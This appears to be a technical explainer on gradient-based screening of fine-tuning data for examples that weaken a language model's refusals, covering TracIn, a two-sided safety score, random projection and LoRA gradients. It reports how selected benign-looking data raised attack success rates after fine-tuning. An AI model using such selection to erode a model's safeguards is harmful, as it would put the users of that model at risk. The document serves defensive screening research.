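# Scaling gradient-based safety screening of fine-tuning data: projections, low-rank gradients and proxy models

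## What does gradient-based safety screening compute, and why is it expensive?

Gradient-based safety screening is a method for finding the examples in a fine-tuning dataset that are most likely to weaken a language model's refusals. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually instructions paired with answers, to fit it to a task. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behavior. Screening scores every example before fine-tuning starts so that the developer can remove those with the highest scores.

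Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The original model answered 11% of the harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 test set. That share rose to 62% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and to 80.5% after fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection. In the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning, but the model's general tendency to comply had risen.

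A small part of the data may cause most of this damage, and that part often looks innocent, so filters that judge only an example's text miss much of it. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) mixed 100 "identity-shift" examples, whose harm is implicit, into 1,000 dialogue summaries. Without any filter, the fine-tuned model answered 75% of harmful test requests. Llama Guard, a widely used content filter, reduced this only to 53%, while a gradient-based filter reduced it to 1%.

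### From one training step to a score

A language model consists of numerical parameters, about seven billion in Llama-2-7B. For an example z (an instruction with its answer), the loss ℓ(z; θ) is low when a model with parameters θ gives that answer a high probability. The per-example gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) contains, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.

Suppose that training takes a single step on z, with learning rate η. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters a short way against the gradient:

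θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

This step also changes the loss on every other example. For some other example z′, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss as

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ⟨∇ℓ(z′; θ), θ′ − θ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Putting the training step in place of θ′ − θ and rearranging gives

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩

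So the loss on z′ falls by about the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. For example, if a model has two parameters and the gradients are (2, 1) for z and (3, −1) for z′, the inner product is 6 − 1 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on z then lowers the loss on z′ by about 0.05. If z′ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a positive inner product means that training on z makes the harmful answer more likely, even if z is a list of tips for saving money.

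This argument comes from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which named the method TracIn. Real training averages gradients over a batch of b examples at each step, so each example's gradient has a weight of 1/b. Because gradients also change as the model learns, TracIn adds up the products at several checkpoints (saved states of the model), weighting each product by the learning rate at that point.

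A screener needs checkpoints before choosing the training data, but producing checkpoints requires training. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for selecting instruction data, gets them from a warm-up run that trains on a random 5% of the dataset for four epochs (full passes) and saves a checkpoint after each. It also adapts the formula to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which rescales each parameter's step according to past gradients. The adapted formula replaces the raw gradient of z with the update that Adam would make.

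The approximation is accurate only when the steps are small. In a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss. The fit can be far worse in a large language model. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026), a case study of the Gemma-4 model, reports a test on five prompts that moved the parameters of one block against the gradient. With a step of length 0.00001, the loss fell by 0.33 to 1.18 times the predicted amount. With a step ten times longer, the ratio of actual to predicted decrease was 0.18 or less on three of the five prompts, and on one of those three the loss rose. Small numerical errors grow unusually large in that model's gradient computation, so this is probably close to a worst case.

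However, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues point out in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) that a screener who only wants to rank examples for removal doesn't need accurate estimates of loss changes. Removal is affected by a different weakness, which is that the score treats the effects of examples as if they simply added up. Xia and colleagues give the case of two identical examples, which get equally high scores although the second copy probably adds less than the first.

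Influence functions, an older method related to TracIn, insert a curvature correction between the two gradients to estimate how the model would differ if z had been absent from training. The correction is an approximate inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For n parameters the Hessian has n² entries, so an exact version is infeasible for a language model. Reddy and colleagues omit the correction, as do Hu and colleagues.

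### The two-sided safety score

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, turned the first-order argument into a test for safety. They began with ten harmful instructions and built a reference set with two halves: the instructions with harmful answers, and the same instructions with safe answers such as refusals. Write g(z) for the gradient of a candidate example scaled to length one, h for the average gradient of the harmful half and s for the average gradient of the safe half. The safety score is then

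score(z) = ⟨g(z), h⟩ − ⟨g(z), s⟩ = ⟨g(z), h − s⟩

Despite the name, a high safety score marks a dangerous example. The right-hand form lets the screener compute h − s once and compare every candidate with that one vector. The subtraction probably helps because both halves contain the same instructions, so it cancels what their gradients have in common and leaves the difference between complying and refusing.

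Scaling the gradients to length one corrects a bias towards short answers. The loss of an answer is an average over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its gradient is an average of token gradients, which Xia and colleagues found tends to be a shorter vector when the answer is longer. If two examples push the model in the same direction but their gradients have lengths 10 and 2, the raw inner product is five times as large for the first. After scaling, the product is a cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. Before normalizing, He and colleagues saw the same preference for short answers. They also computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer.

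Later work on safety screening builds on their main experiment. They scored Alpaca and Dolly with Llama-2-7B-Chat, after using keywords to remove openly harmful examples and examples meant for safety training. They then fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-scoring examples, five times with different random seeds, and gave it 520 harmful instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses rated 5, and it was 0% for the original model. The table gives the mean ASR in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs in brackets.

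| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 (8.6) | 8.2 (5.0) |
| 100 highest by two-sided score | 66.5 (5.5) | 53.3 (17.4) |
| 100 lowest by two-sided score | 3.8 (1.3) | 17.5 (12.0) |
| 100 highest, harmful references only | 46.6 (17.2) | 4.9 (1.2) |
| 100 lowest, harmful references only | 53.1 (10.5) | 47.9 (16.1) |
| Whole dataset | 34.6 (9.2) | 44.8 (8.2) |

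On Alpaca, the 100 selected examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave an ASR of 65.8%. They also did more damage than the whole dataset, though that comparison is loose because the model trained on the small sets for five epochs and on the full datasets for one, with larger batches. Ranking with harmful references alone failed, since the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than the highest-scoring ones. The two-sided score ordered these two groups correctly, but on Dolly its lowest-scoring 100 examples still gave a higher average ASR than random data, so it was better at finding the most harmful examples than the safest.

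The selected Alpaca examples also weakened three other chat models. A second method in the same paper, which compares hidden activations, reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 71.0% on Alpaca but only 31.8% on Dolly. Reddy and colleagues mistakenly attribute the ASR of over 70% to gradient selection.

Zhang and colleagues later tested the two-sided score on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 1,000 selected examples and three sets of harmful requests. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and test, the selected examples led to a higher ASR than random ones. The margin was sometimes small. For Llama 3.1 and Alpaca on DirectHarm4, the ASR was 28.5% with selected examples and 26.25% with random ones.

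Hu and colleagues build the reference from one harmful request instead of a set of written answers. They measure how much more strongly the model favours starting its response with "I", as refusals often do, than with "Sure". They then score each candidate by the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of that difference.

### Why training does not supply per-example gradients

Training software produces only the sum of the gradients over each batch, because that is all the optimizer needs. A screener needs a separate gradient for each example, so it can't simply collect them from ordinary training.

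Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a weight matrix. During the backward pass, each layer receives a second vector δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. One token's contribution to the weight gradient is the outer product δaᵀ, which is as large as the weight matrix. Training software stacks the a and δ vectors of all the tokens in a batch into two matrices and multiplies them. This multiplication sums the outer products as it computes them, so the software never stores a single example's gradient.

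Running the examples one at a time would separate their gradients, but *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015) explains that this is slow because backpropagation is fast only when it processes many examples in parallel. A better method is to capture a and δ for each example and do the last multiplication separately. *R&B* (2025), a method for balancing training data, does this to compute exact gradients for linear layers from a single backward pass. Hu and colleagues did the same with "hooks", small functions that the software calls whenever a layer runs.

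Separating the gradients solves the speed problem but creates a memory problem. For a batch of B examples and a network of L layers of width d, the separate gradients take up memory proportional to B × L × d², according to *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026). That paper is about private training, which also needs information about individual gradients because it limits the effect of any one example. Private training can avoid the memory problem because it needs only the length of each gradient, which ghost clipping computes from a and δ without building the gradient, as *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) describes. Length is of little help in screening, which relies on the gradient's direction.

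### The cost as a product

Full scoring means scoring every example with uncompressed gradients of all the parameters of the target model, the model that the developer will fine-tune, at every chosen checkpoint. Its cost is a product:

total cost = cost of one gradient feature × number of examples × number of checkpoints

A gradient feature is the vector that the screener keeps for one example at one checkpoint. Full scoring keeps the whole gradient, while methods that use fewer resources keep a shorter vector. Each feature takes time to compute and space to store.

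Screening needs a forward and a backward pass for each example, just as training does. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that computing gradients for a whole dataset takes about as long as one epoch of training. Hu and colleagues measured almost exactly that, and their screening adds 25% to the time of a typical four-epoch fine-tuning run. They use one checkpoint, the model before fine-tuning. Scoring with four checkpoints would take about as long as the fine-tuning itself, and the warm-up run would add more time.

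Storage grows much faster. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB when stored in 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. Reddy and colleagues screened Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Storing uncompressed gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model for every example would take about 13 petabytes (13 million gigabytes), or about 53 petabytes for four checkpoints. Reading 13 petabytes at 10 GB per second takes 15 days.

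A screener with a fixed reference set can avoid storing gradients by computing each one, taking its inner product with h − s, and keeping only the resulting number. But a new reference set, say for a different kind of harm, then requires another pass over the whole dataset, whereas stored features can be reused. Even compressed features can be slow to use. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 queries with 233,000 stored examples under an earlier compression method, and loading the features took 96% of the 211 seconds.

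In LESS, Xia and colleagues used a shorter feature, storing 8,192 numbers for each of about 270,000 examples at each of four checkpoints. Multiplying these together at two bytes per number gives 17.7 GB, the size they report, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Computing the features still took 48 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### Measuring what a shortcut loses

Scores that take less compute to calculate are useful if they rank the examples in nearly the same order as full scoring, but the full scores can be close together. On a scale from −1 to 1, He et al. found an average cosine similarity to the harmful gradients of 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for school mathematics problems and −0.04 for random examples. An approximation error of a few hundredths could reverse that order.

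Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings of the same examples. If d is the difference between an example's two ranks and n is the number of examples, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. For example, if full scoring ranks five examples A, B, C, D, E and a method that uses less compute ranks them B, A, C, D, E, two examples have each moved one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

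Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked examples under one scoring that are also in the top k under the other, so it measures agreement only at the end of the ranking where examples are removed. In the example just given, both scorings put A and B in the top two, so the overlap is 100%. If the cheap method had returned A, C, B, D, E, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.9, but the top-2 overlap would be 50%. A developer who removes two examples would then keep B, which full scoring marks as dangerous, and remove C unnecessarily.

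AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Computing it requires labels marking which examples are truly bad. If two bad examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the bad example scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

ASR measures the trained model rather than the ranking. A model that answers 3 of 10 harmful test requests has an ASR of 30%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as an answer. When He et al. counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, the ASR of the model trained on their selected Alpaca examples rose from 66.5% to 95.8%. It is therefore safest to compare ASRs only within a single paper.

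A high Spearman correlation with full scoring means that a shortcut ranks examples much as the first-order score does, but that score is itself an approximation. Li and colleagues use the same statistic in a harder test, retraining models on subsets of the data and correlating the predicted results with the actual ones.

### Which part of the product each shortcut reduces

The shortcuts reduce different terms of the product, and several do not reduce the most time-consuming one. In the entries below, a LoRA adapter is a pair of small trainable matrices whose product the model adds to a frozen weight matrix. A proxy model is a smaller or compressed model that computes the scores in place of the target model.

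| Shortcut | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection (multiplying the gradient by a random matrix to get a short vector) | Storage per feature | Forward and backward passes, plus the work of projecting |
| Gradients of LoRA adapters only | Storage per feature and part of the backward pass | The forward pass and the backward path through the frozen layers |
| Low-rank factors of each gradient | Storage per feature | Forward and backward passes |
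| Using only the top layers | Storage per feature and most of the backward pass | The forward pass |
| Reading fewer tokens | Computation per feature | Storage per feature |
| Scoring fewer examples | Number of examples | The full cost of each example scored |
| Using fewer checkpoints | Number of checkpoints | The full cost at each checkpoint kept |
| Scoring with a proxy model | Computation and, usually, storage per feature | Number of examples and checkpoints |

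## How does random projection shrink gradients, and what error does it add?

Random projection shortens a gradient with billions of entries to a feature with a few thousand while roughly preserving inner products. This works because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984). As Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) state it in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, features with a length of about log(n)/ε² are enough to keep every pairwise distance among any n vectors within a factor of 1 ± ε. The required length doesn't depend on the length of the original vectors, so a model with seven billion parameters needs no longer a feature than one with seven million. Halving the error requires a feature four times as long, but going from a thousand examples to a million only doubles the required length.

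For vectors of length one, distances determine inner products, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2⟨u, v⟩, but the error in the inner product does not shrink when the inner product is small. Two gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.05 have a squared distance of 1.9. An error of 1% in that squared distance changes the cosine by about 0.01, a fifth of its value.

### Building the matrix

Let P be the number of parameters and d the number of entries in each feature vector. The random matrix R has d rows and P columns, and each entry is independently +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The feature of a gradient g is Rg. Candidates and references must use the same R, or their features are not comparable. Xia and colleagues leave out the factor 1/√d, which makes no difference once they scale the features to norm one.

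For example, the two gradients from the previous section, (2, 1) and (3, −1), have an inner product of 5. A row with signs (+, +) turns them into 3 and 2, whose product is 6. A row with signs (+, −) turns them into 1 and 4, whose product is 4. The other two sign patterns give 6 and 4 again. Each row's estimate is therefore too high or too low by 1, and the average over the four patterns is exactly 5.

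The same happens with longer vectors. For a row r of plus and minus ones,

(r·u)(r·v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ rᵢrⱼuᵢvⱼ

The first sum is the true inner product, because rᵢ² is always 1. The second is noise, and it averages zero because rᵢrⱼ is +1 as often as −1. Comparing two features averages d of these estimates, so if u and v have length one and cosine c, the variance of the result is

(1 + c² − 2Σᵢ uᵢ²vᵢ²) / d

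For nearly orthogonal gradients, c² is close to zero. The last term is also small unless both gradients are concentrated in the same few parameters. When both terms are small, the standard deviation is about 1/√d, regardless of the number of parameters. It is 0.011 for d = 8,192, the length that Xia and colleagues use, and 0.031 for d = 1,024.

### Comparing the noise with real differences

Suppose a screener uses a random projection to measure the average cosines that He and colleagues found: 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for school mathematics problems and −0.04 for random examples. Each example's score has its own error, so the error in the difference between two unrelated examples' scores has a standard deviation of √2/√d, which is 0.016 at d = 8,192 and 0.044 at d = 1,024. If the errors are roughly normal, the chance of ranking a pair in the wrong order is as follows.

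| Pair of examples | True gap | Wrong order at d = 8,192 | Wrong order at d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and mathematics problem | 0.04 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Mathematics problem and random example | 0.05 | 0.07% | 13% |
| List and random example | 0.09 | Almost never | 2% |

These cosines are group averages, and individual examples vary more. He et al. report a standard deviation of 0.0032 for random data, but that is the spread among five sample averages. If each sample held 100 examples, as in their fine-tuning experiments, the standard deviation across individual examples would be about ten times as large, or 0.032. If the true scores are normally distributed with that standard deviation, the Spearman correlation between projected and unprojected scores would be about 0.94 at d = 8,192 and 0.70 at d = 1,024.

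Projection adds less noise to the two-sided score when the harmful gradient h and the safe gradient s are similar. Projection is linear, so subtracting the projected s from the projected h gives the same result as projecting h − s, and the noise is about ‖h − s‖/√d. If h and s have length one and a cosine of 0.9, h − s has a length of 0.45, and the noise at d = 8,192 is about 0.005, compared with 0.011 for either gradient alone. The differences between candidates' scores may shrink too, so the subtraction doesn't necessarily make the ranking more accurate.

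### Why long lists are harder

A developer who screens a million examples cares most about the highest-ranked ones, where the largest errors are also concentrated. The largest of a million normally distributed errors is about five standard deviations above zero, or roughly 0.05 at d = 8,192 and 0.15 at d = 1,024.

Suppose a dataset contains a million ordinary examples with a true cosine of −0.04 and 1,000 lists with a true cosine of 0.05, and the developer removes everything scoring above 0.05. At d = 1,024, an ordinary example is removed if error raises its score by more than 2.9 standard deviations. About one in 500 ordinary examples, or 2,000, are removed this way. Half of the lists, or 500, are also removed, so four fifths of the removed examples are ordinary. At d = 8,192, an ordinary example would need an error of eight standard deviations, so practically none would be removed.

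The logarithm in the lemma comes from the largest of the n errors, which is about √(2 ln n / d). Keeping every error below ε therefore requires a projected dimension d of about 2 ln n / ε². For a million examples, that is about 11,000 for a maximum error of 0.05 and about 276,000 for a maximum error of 0.01, which is far larger than any dimension used in the work described here. Projection can separate groups whose scores differ by several hundredths, but it can't reproduce the exact order of examples with nearly equal scores.

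Examples with similar gradients get similar errors because the same matrix projects them all, so a cluster of near-duplicates can move up or down the ranking together.

### What happens when the feature is shorter

Xia and colleagues tested four feature lengths by selecting the best 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of three benchmarks, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on those examples and measuring its performance. MMLU tests factual knowledge, TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and BBH tests reasoning.

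| Selection | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| d = 1,024 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 39.3 | 48.4 |
| d = 2,048 | 51.2 | 56.3 | 39.0 | 48.8 |
| d = 4,096 | 50.5 | 56.8 | 40.4 | 49.2 |
| d = 8,192 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 41.3 | 49.7 |

(The paper prints 45.2 as the random average, but its three scores average 46.0.) The shortest feature kept about two thirds of the gain over random selection. Differences between neighbouring rows may be chance, because each feature length had only one training run and scores in the paper's main experiments typically varied by about half a point between runs. The test is also more forgiving than safety screening, since selecting 13,500 useful examples tolerates many mistakes, while a developer looking for the 100 most dangerous examples needs the very top of the ranking to be accurate.

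In a later experiment, projection seems to improve the selection. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, choose examples that are relevant to a task but have gradients unlike those already chosen. They start with features of 8,192 numbers each and project them a second time to compare the candidates with each other. Performance on MMLU was best with 1,024 numbers and levelled off at 2,048. It fell to 45.1 with full-length gradients, lower than with any projection they tried.

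Zhao and colleagues explain the drop by saying that cosines between very long vectors are close to zero, and that projection makes related examples look more similar. But random projection leaves cosines unchanged on average and only adds noise. The drop is larger than the variation between runs in their main results, so it probably has another cause, such as a difference in how the two versions weigh relevance against variety. It is weak evidence that shorter features are better, and it doesn't bear directly on a safety score, which doesn't penalize similarity among the candidates.

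### Generating the matrix on the fly

A matrix of random signs is too large to store. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *TRAK* when they traced the outputs of a 300-million-parameter language model back to its training data. A matrix that reduces each of that model's gradients to 1,024 numbers takes up 1.2 terabytes at four bytes per entry. For a 7-billion-parameter model and d = 8,192, the matrix takes up 57 terabytes even at one byte per entry.

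Their program therefore generates the matrix in pieces instead of holding all of it at once. For each block of the gradient, it generates the random signs, multiplies the block by them, adds the result to a running total and discards the signs. Starting the random-number generator from the same seed produces the same signs for the next gradient, so the features remain comparable. Xia and colleagues also use this program.

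The method saves memory but not arithmetic. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) notes that the method's running time grows in proportion to d and that it needs specialized GPU code.

A rough count shows how much this matters. Multiplying a gradient by a dense matrix takes about 2Pd operations. A full backward pass takes about 4P operations per token, or 4PT for an example with T tokens. The ratio of the two is d/(2T), so projection is relatively more expensive for short examples. The examples in Xia and colleagues' data average roughly 320 tokens, and their LoRA adapter has 135 million parameters, about 2% of the model. The costs for one such example are then:

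| Operation | Arithmetic operations | Relative to a full backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Full backward pass, 7 billion parameters | 9 trillion | 1 |
| Projecting the full gradient to 8,192 numbers | 115 trillion | 13 |
| Projecting the adapter gradient to 8,192 numbers | 2.2 trillion | 0.25 |

Dense projection of a full gradient would therefore take far more compute than the gradient itself. With an adapter, projection is practical but still adds about half the compute of the backward pass, which is itself shorter because it skips the gradients of the frozen weights. The count excludes the time for generating signs and moving data, which depends on the hardware.

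### Sparse and structured projections

A sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss projection avoids most of the arithmetic of a dense one because each entry of the gradient contributes to only a few entries of the feature, often just one. With one position per entry, the program gives each gradient entry a random sign and adds it to a randomly chosen position in the feature. The work is then proportional to P, regardless of the feature's length, and the variance of the inner product is the same as for a dense matrix of random signs.

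Structured projections reach a similar result by combining random signs with fast transforms related to the Fourier transform. The fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss projection takes about P log P + d log P operations instead of Pd. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* introduces two structured designs whose running time does not grow with d.

Keeping a random subset of the gradient's entries and ignoring the rest takes even less compute. Such a mask is about as accurate as a projection when the gradient is spread evenly over the parameters. But if a few entries make up most of the gradient, the mask will probably miss them, whereas a projection mixes every entry into the feature.

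*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on several models using Park and colleagues' linear datamodeling score (LDS). LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results of retraining on subsets of the data. The table shows the results for Music Transformer, a model that generates music, with the total projection time for the longer feature.

| Projection | LDS at d = 2,048 | LDS at d = 8,192 | Time at d = 8,192 |
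|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.291 | 0.401 | 270 s |
| Sparse | 0.306 | 0.386 | 21 s |
| Random mask, then sparse | 0.284 | 0.341 | 2.7 s |
| Random mask only | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.5 s |

Sparse projection was nearly as accurate as the fast method and took less than a tenth of the time. A dense matrix was too large for the processor's memory. A dense matrix did fit for a small digit classifier, where dense and sparse projection to 8,192 numbers both scored about 0.435, but dense projection took 10.8 seconds and sparse projection took 0.5 seconds. The mask alone scored 0.432 on this classifier, so its failure on Music Transformer would have been hard to predict from the smaller test.

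Sparse projection is hard to run efficiently on graphics processors because many threads add to the same position at once. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues wrote code to reduce these collisions. Because projection remains a bottleneck in GraSS, *FlashSketch* (2026) designs the sparse matrix together with the code that applies it.

Faster projection has a limited effect on the total time. A variant of GraSS compresses gradients inside each layer without building them in full. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 4,096 numbers per layer, its compression step processed about 74,000 tokens per second, compared with about 27,000 for an earlier method that projects each layer from two sides. The whole process, including the forward and backward passes, sped up only from 7,400 to 8,700 tokens per second.

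### Projection with a curvature correction

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma applies to plain inner products and cosines, but Hu, Hu and colleagues show that it does not cover influence functions, whose curvature correction contains an inverse matrix, F⁻¹. The inverse greatly magnifies directions in which the curvature is small. If projection merges two of these directions, no later calculation can separate them. Without further measures, d must be at least the rank of F, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. In large models the rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so each example in a dataset of 270,000 would need a feature vector of about 270,000 numbers.

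The usual remedy is to add a small constant λ to every eigenvalue of F (the curvature in one of its principal directions) before inverting the matrix. The required length then depends on the effective dimension, the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over all eigenvalues μ. For eigenvalues of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, so the effective dimension is about 2.5, although the rank is 4. The reduction can be much greater in a large model, where most eigenvalues are tiny. But a larger λ also changes the score, so a screener can't raise it freely to shorten the features.

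Projection also adds error when a reference gradient lies partly outside the span of the training gradients. The part outside the span doesn't affect the exact score, but it does affect the score computed after projection. Harmful answers are deliberately unlike the candidates, so a screener who used a curvature correction would probably encounter this error. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

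*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses a related failure in TRAK, which also uses a correction of this kind. Under the paper's assumptions, projecting P parameters to d numbers reduces an example's estimated influence on itself by a factor of about d/P, but reduces the upper bound on the estimated influence of unrelated examples by only about √(d/P). If d is a hundredth of P, the self-influence becomes about 100 times smaller and the bound only about 10 times smaller, so projecting to too few numbers can hide the most influential examples.

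Random projection is still common for curvature-corrected scores. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on models with about 100 million parameters, applies random signs to each weight matrix separately. The safety scores of He and colleagues contain no curvature correction, so the simple noise of 1/√d applies to them and no such precautions are needed.

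## Can gradients of adapters or low-rank factors stand in for full gradients?

Random projection shortens a gradient after the screener has computed it. A screener can also compute less, either by taking gradients only for a small adapter attached to the model or by using the structure of each layer's gradient to compress it without forming the full gradient.

### What an adapter's gradient contains

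A LoRA adapter replaces an m × n weight matrix W with W + sBA, where B is m × r, A is r × n, and s is a fixed scale. Training freezes W and changes only A and B. The rank r is small, so A and B have fewer entries than W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 128, A and B together have 1.05 million entries, while W has 16.8 million.

Let G be the example's full gradient, the m × n matrix of derivatives with respect to the entries of W. A small change dB in B changes the layer's weights by s dB A, so the loss changes by ⟨G, s dB A⟩, which equals ⟨sGAᵀ, dB⟩. The same argument works for A, and the two gradients are

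∇_B = sGAᵀ and ∇_A = sBᵀG

At the start of training, A usually contains random numbers and B is zero, so the adapter doesn't yet change the model's output. Because B is zero, the gradient for A is zero for every example. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) points out that a gradient score computed at this stage depends only on the gradient for B.

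The gradient for B is a one-sided random projection of G. It multiplies every row of G by the same random matrix Aᵀ, which shortens each row from n numbers to r. Suppose that r = 1, s = 1, A = (1, −1), and G has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). The gradient for B is then (2, −2). If G instead has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), the gradient for B is (0, 0), so the adapter gradient captures nothing from the example. A higher rank makes such a complete loss of information unlikely.

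In *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) use untrained adapters this way. If the entries of A have variance 1/r, the inner product of two B-gradients equals the full inner product on average, up to the constant factor s². They chose 10,000 Alpaca examples with dissimilar gradients and fine-tuned Llama-7B on them. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a reference model's 26% of the time, compared with 18% for random examples and 21% for examples chosen by the model's embeddings. On the more varied UltraChat dataset, the gain over random selection was only one point. The adapter gradients therefore contain useful information, but the experiment doesn't compare them with full gradients.

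A one-sided projection can be noisier than the length of its features suggests, because all the rows share one matrix. Take two gradients of length one that each come from a single token, δaᵀ and δ′a′ᵀ, where a is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of its output. With normally distributed entries in A, the variance of the estimated inner product is

(δ·δ′)² (1 + (a·a′)²) / r

If the output gradients point the same way and the inputs are unrelated, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√r, or 0.088 at rank 128, even though the feature has 524,288 numbers. The noise almost vanishes if the output gradients are nearly unrelated too. Each layer has its own random A, so the errors partly cancel across layers. With 128 equally weighted layers, the standard deviation falls from 0.088 to about 0.008.

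### What a warm-up run changes

Once training starts, B is no longer zero. If Ḡ is the average gradient of the first batch, one step of plain gradient descent moves B from zero to −ηsḠAᵀ. A candidate's gradient for A is then −ηs²AḠᵀG, which depends on how much G overlaps with the gradient that the warm-up data produced. As training continues, B comes to cover the output directions in which the warm-up data push the layer. The inner product of two examples' adapter gradients is now

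s² (⟨G₁Aᵀ, G₂Aᵀ⟩ + ⟨BᵀG₁, BᵀG₂⟩)

The adapter still misses any part of G that is orthogonal to both the rows of A and the columns of B. At rank 128 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this part contains about 94% of the dimensions. Before the warm-up, the missing directions are random, so the score is correct on average. After the warm-up, they are the directions that the warm-up data used least. Leaving them out improves the score if later fine-tuning uses the same directions as the warm-up, but a warm-up on a random sample of harmless data may hardly use the directions through which a rare kind of harm acts.

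How much this loss matters depends on how the developer will fine-tune. If the developer continues training the same adapter, W stays frozen, and the adapter gradient covers every parameter that will change. If the developer updates all the weights, the adapter score is only an approximation.

### LESS from start to finish

LESS combines adapters with random projection. Xia and colleagues proceed as follows:

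1. They train a LoRA adapter in the warm-up run, which gives four checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, they compute every candidate's adapter gradient and convert it into the update that Adam would make.
3. They compute plain adapter gradients for the reference examples.
4. They project both kinds of vector to 8,192 numbers and store the candidates' features for reuse.
5. At each checkpoint, they average the reference features and take the cosine between this average and each candidate's feature. They then add up the cosines over the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.
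6. They select the highest-scoring 5% and train the target model on them.

Only the candidates go through the Adam conversion because only they would cause an update. The references keep their plain gradients, which measure how the loss responds to that update. The conversion can change the score considerably. Adam divides each entry by the typical size of that parameter's past gradients, so if two entries are both 1 and the typical sizes are 10 and 0.1, they become 0.1 and 10. Adam also adds a running average of earlier gradients, which is the same for every candidate at a checkpoint and so makes their updates more alike than their gradients.

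When a task has several subtasks, LESS gives each candidate its highest score on any of them. A safety screener could do the same with different kinds of harm, so that an example close to one kind scores high even if it is far from the others.

The warm-up run supplies Adam's running averages and lets the model adapt to the format of the data. Xia and colleagues tested the value of warm-up by selecting data with Llama-2-7B models given different amounts of it, then training Llama-2-7B on each selection.

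| Model used for scoring | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Base model, no warm-up | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Chat model, no warm-up | 47.9 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 5% of the data | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| Warm-up on 25% | 51.3 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 49.9 |
| Warm-up on all the data | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

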